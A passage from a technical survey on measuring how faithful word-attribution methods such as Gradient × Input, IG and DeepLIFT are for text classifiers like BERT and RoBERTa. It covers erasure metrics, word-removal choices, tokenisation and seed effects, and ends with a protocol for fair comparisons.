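Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model turns logits into probabilities. If the gap between a classifier's two logits is 7 and removing the top words reduces it to 1, the predicted class's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.731, a comprehensiveness of 0.27. Dividing both logits by 2, a common way to make a model less overconfident, changes neither its predictions nor Gradient × Input's ranking of the words. But the gap then goes from 3.5 to 0.5, the probability falls from 0.971 to 0.622, and comprehensiveness rises to 0.35.

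The model's output on a nearly empty text also matters. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) replaced words with the unknown-word token, in the order given by IG, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of words replaced. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate (F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7), but fidelity was 30.4 on BERT and 11.8 on RoBERTa. RoBERTa's prediction never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so keeping the same prediction is arguably the right behaviour. On SST-2 the fidelity gap was much smaller, at 49.1 against 45.5.

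In one of their SST-2 examples, the model assigned the fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 0.991 probability of being positive. That probability fell to 0.717 after "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" were removed, then rose to 0.948 when only "words" remained. This model apparently tends to predict "positive" when almost no text remains, so the predicted class's probability has less room to fall for texts it classifies as positive than for texts it classifies as negative.

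Some papers, including Zhao and Aletras, try to correct for this by dividing comprehensiveness by the fall in probability when all the text is removed. This correction assumes that the probability is about as low as it can go when the text is empty. If we treat the text with one word left as empty, the normalised score in the example is 0.274 / 0.043 ≈ 6.4, when it should be at most 1.

### How the words are removed

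Deleting a word, masking it and replacing its vector with zeros produce three different inputs, and these may not resemble the training data. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and recorded how much accuracy dropped, using ten training runs of BERT and ten of RoBERTa on each of SST-2 and SNLI. Accuracy dropped least with the mask token and with a variant that stops the model attending to the removed tokens. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion reduced it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Because the missing words were the same, these differences come from the removal method.

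Hase and colleagues object to measuring word importance with unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data. They accept that the model really does give those outputs and that the missing words caused the change. But suppose we fine-tune BERT to classify single words and then test it by masking. Every masked input is the same lone mask token, which was not in the fine-tuning data, so the model's output there depends largely on pre-training and the random seed. Each word's importance is then measured against that arbitrary output.

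Altered inputs are more unfamiliar to some models than to others. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted how many altered SST-2 sentences a model rated as less likely than 99% of the originals. For a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, this was at most 2.3% of the sentences altered by deletion, masking and similar operations, close to the 1% expected by chance. For the instruction-tuned version, it ranged from 20% to nearly 100%. The fine-tuned model's low figures may understate how unfamiliar the inputs are, because training it to output labels could have made its sentence likelihoods less informative.

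The choice of replacement can also change which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 image classifier with over 2,000 ImageNet images. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, the paper's term for the value that replaces removed pixels. For a linear model, the paper proves that Gradient × Input, IG and occlusion are optimal if the test sets features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if it adds uniform noise, whose effect depends on a feature's weight but not on its value.

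All of that evidence comes from images, where a grey patch and a blurred patch differ considerably, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for text. In Enguehard's tables, the order of Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT reversed when the mask token replaced padding. This suggests that the effect can be large, though the reference input changed too.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) provides a cleaner test on text. It keeps the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other examples, excluding words that signal a label. The win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that preserve less of the model's original score than the selected tokens do. Basu and Chakraborty applied this test to attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which they prompted instead of fine-tuning.

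With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, which is worse than random. Gradient scores account for 14 of the 18. On SST-2, gradients fell below 50% on five of the seven models, and in some reviews they ranked "a" first and ignored "gorgeous". But nine of the 18 win rates are within five points of 50%, and the paper's confidence interval for a win rate of 34% extends more than five points either way, so those nine may be no worse than random.

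Switching from deletion to infilling moved attention across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The largest change was a drop from 86.4% to 42.6% on e-SNLI with Llama 3.2. In a smaller test on 100 SST-2 texts with GPT-2, two methods swapped order.

| Removal | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Padding | 13.4% | 21.6% |

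The normal text GPT-2 was trained on does not contain mask or padding tokens, and Basu and Chakraborty regard the model's outputs on them as degenerate. They recommend deletion and infilling for generative models. However, infilling with words from other reviews can introduce sentiment that the blacklist misses.

### Erasing part of a word

The soft metrics that Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023 remove parts of a word's embedding instead of whole words. Soft sufficiency keeps each number in the embedding with a probability equal to the word's score, and soft comprehensiveness removes it with that probability. The input changes gradually, and there is no cut-off to choose.

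Across all five attribution methods, the share of cases in which a method beat random scores averaged 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the averages were 0.462 for the soft version and 0.349 for the ordinary one. Even the highest average, 0.529, is barely better than chance. Ties, rather than better results for random scores, may explain some of the figures below 0.5, because a tie counts as a loss. Two explanations can tie on comprehensiveness because its formula counts every rise in probability as zero.

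DeepLIFT rose from fourth place to first under soft comprehensiveness. This could be due to the scale of its scores, the problem that Huang and Chan later tried to correct.

### Length and tokenisation

A fixed 20% cut-off covers about 4 words in a typical SST-2 sentence and dozens in an IMDB review. Basu and Chakraborty report that the choice of attribution method matters less for long texts. The win rates of attention and gradients differed by at most 2.1 points on IMDB, compared with up to 11.8 on SST-2. Those figures come from trying several prompts on GPT-2, which could barely do the task on IMDB, where it classified at most 42% of reviews correctly. The seven-model results are better support, because the average gap between the two methods with deletion was about 10 points on SST-2 and 5 on IMDB.

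The pattern does not hold for BERT. On SST-2, the methods kept between 39% and 62% of the original signal, with LIME best and gradients worst. On IMDB, the range was wider, from 15% to 52%, and gradients were best. Methods therefore do not always converge on long reviews, and the best method on SST-2 may not be the best on IMDB.

The effect of the removal method also depends on text length. For Llama 3.2, attention's win rate on SST-2 was about 53% with either deletion or infilling, but on IMDB it was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infilling. Deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves a strange text, while infilling preserves its length.

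Tokenisation changes what "the top 20%" refers to. If one tokenizer splits a sentence into 25 tokens and another into 40, the test removes 5 tokens from the first and 8 from the second, and some of the 8 may be fragments of words whose other fragments stay. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) compared two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, with monolingual BERT and RoBERTa models on 15 tasks in five languages. They used five attribution methods, including Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT, and suspect that tokenisation explains much of the difference in faithfulness they found. The table shows some of the average scores, divided by the score of a random ranking, so 1 means no better than random.

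| Metric and language | BERT | mBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, English | 1.525 | 1.604 | 1.588 | 1.210 |
| Comprehensiveness, French | 1.057 | 1.259 | 1.510 | 1.055 |
| Soft comprehensiveness, English | 1.201 | 1.204 | 1.200 | 1.195 |
| Soft comprehensiveness, French | 1.100 | 1.102 | 1.095 | 1.099 |

On the ordinary metrics, scores were generally lower on XLM-R than on its single-language counterparts, but higher on mBERT than on its counterparts. Accuracy was similar throughout. Zhao and Aletras conclude that attribution methods are less faithful on larger multilingual models, and that the gap grows the more the tokenizer splits words.

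The gaps almost vanish in the soft scores, which complicates this conclusion. Attribution may be no less faithful on XLM-R, and the model may just react differently to missing words. But soft scores so close to 1 may also be too insensitive to detect a real gap. Dividing by a random ranking's score removes a model's general sensitivity to missing words, but the best attainable score can still differ between models. With only two multilingual models, which differ in training data as well as size, any claim about the effect of size is guesswork.

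How much a tokenizer splits words doesn't predict the scores on its own. In Basu and Chakraborty's results, GPT-2's tokenizer splits Hindi far more than French, yet attention had a win rate of 65.4% in Hindi and 15.8% in French. The datasets also differed, and on English SST-2 sentences translated into French, attention's win rate was 37.6%.

### The same model trained twice

Two classifiers with the same architecture, pre-trained encoder and training data can still rank words differently. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) changed only the random starting values of the layers added on top of the encoder. They compared each model's top 25% of tokens on texts where both models made the same prediction. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both top sets divided by the number in either, so two random sets would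 overlap by about 14%.

| Model | SST-2, plain gradient | SST-2, IG | IMDB, plain gradient | IMDB, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 53% | 72% | 65% |
| RoBERTa | 53% | 37% | 47% | 36% |
| DistilBERT | 73% | 71% | 78% | 82% |

An overlap of 36% means the two top sets share only about half of their tokens. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports similar overlaps, from 33% to 44%, for attention scores across four starting points of one classifier.

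Zafar and colleagues treat this as a failure of the attribution methods, since the two models are nearly equivalent in function, but that seems too strong. Models that agree on most labels can still use different words to reach them, so both sets of scores could be right. The result does rule out treating one checkpoint's explanations as facts about "BERT on SST-2".

A BERT whose added layers had random, untrained weights produced plain-gradient rankings on SST-2 that overlapped with the trained model's by 69%, more than the 63% overlap between two trained models. These rankings still beat random ones at finding words whose removal changes the model's prediction, even though that prediction was meaningless. Beating a random ranking is therefore an easy test to pass, because some of what a gradient reflects comes from the pre-trained encoder and has nothing to do with sentiment.

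### Training the model on masked text

If masked inputs are a problem because the model has never seen them, we can train the model on them. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every training text, keeping its label and between 5% and 50% of its tokens. Madsen and colleagues mask half the texts in each batch, drawing a separate masking rate between 0% and 100% for each one. They then use a statistical test to detect unfamiliar inputs, comparing the model's internal vectors on the test inputs with those on masked validation texts. Passing the test doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar.

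The training does what the metric requires. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, it improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and made the ways of removing words almost interchangeable. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

Scores on the erasure metrics were often worse for models trained with masking. On BoolQ, the best of the randomly drawn word sets had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 on ordinary models and 0.32 on those trained with masking. Much of the higher score presumably came from word sets that happened to confuse the ordinary models. On SNLI, IG's score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 while LIME's fell from 0.82 to 0.75, so the gap shrank by about a third.

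However, the scores now explain a different model. Someone who has to explain a classifier already in use learns little from a retrained version, which may have learned to rely on other words because the usual ones were often missing. The training may also favor some attribution methods over others. Madsen and colleagues report that masking-based methods such as leave-one-out became consistently more faithful, while only some gradient methods did. These drawbacks are much smaller for a developer who can choose the training procedure before release, because the retrained model is the one people will use.

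### A protocol for comparisons

Holding the model fixed and comparing methods text by text reduces most of these problems. Suppose three reviews give method A comprehensiveness scores of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.30, and method B scores of 0.55, 0.01 and 0.26. The scores vary so much between reviews that separate intervals for A and B would overlap almost entirely. But A scores higher on every review, by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04, and an interval for the paired difference would be much narrower because these differences barely vary.

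A comparison of Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT and a new method on a sentiment classifier should then include the following:

- **One named checkpoint for all methods.** To generalise to an architecture, repeat the comparison on several training runs. To compare models with each other, normalise by each model's attainable range.
- **The output explained, the aggregation and the reference input.** Report signed and unsigned scores for the simple methods, and give DeepLIFT and IG the same reference.
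- **At least two ways of removing words.** For BERT-type models, mask tokens and deletion are a reasonable pair. If the order of two methods changes between them, report it as unresolved.
- **A floor and a ceiling.** Score many random rankings for the floor. For the ceiling, use beam search on short texts, or leave-one-out where search takes too long, bearing in mind that leave-one-out can fall well below the true maximum.
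- **Intervals for paired differences.** Resample the texts, and the training runs too if there are several, as Hase and colleagues do.
- **The software version.** For DeepLIFT, confirm that the library applied the finite differences by checking that the scores differ from the plain gradient multiplied by the same difference from the reference.
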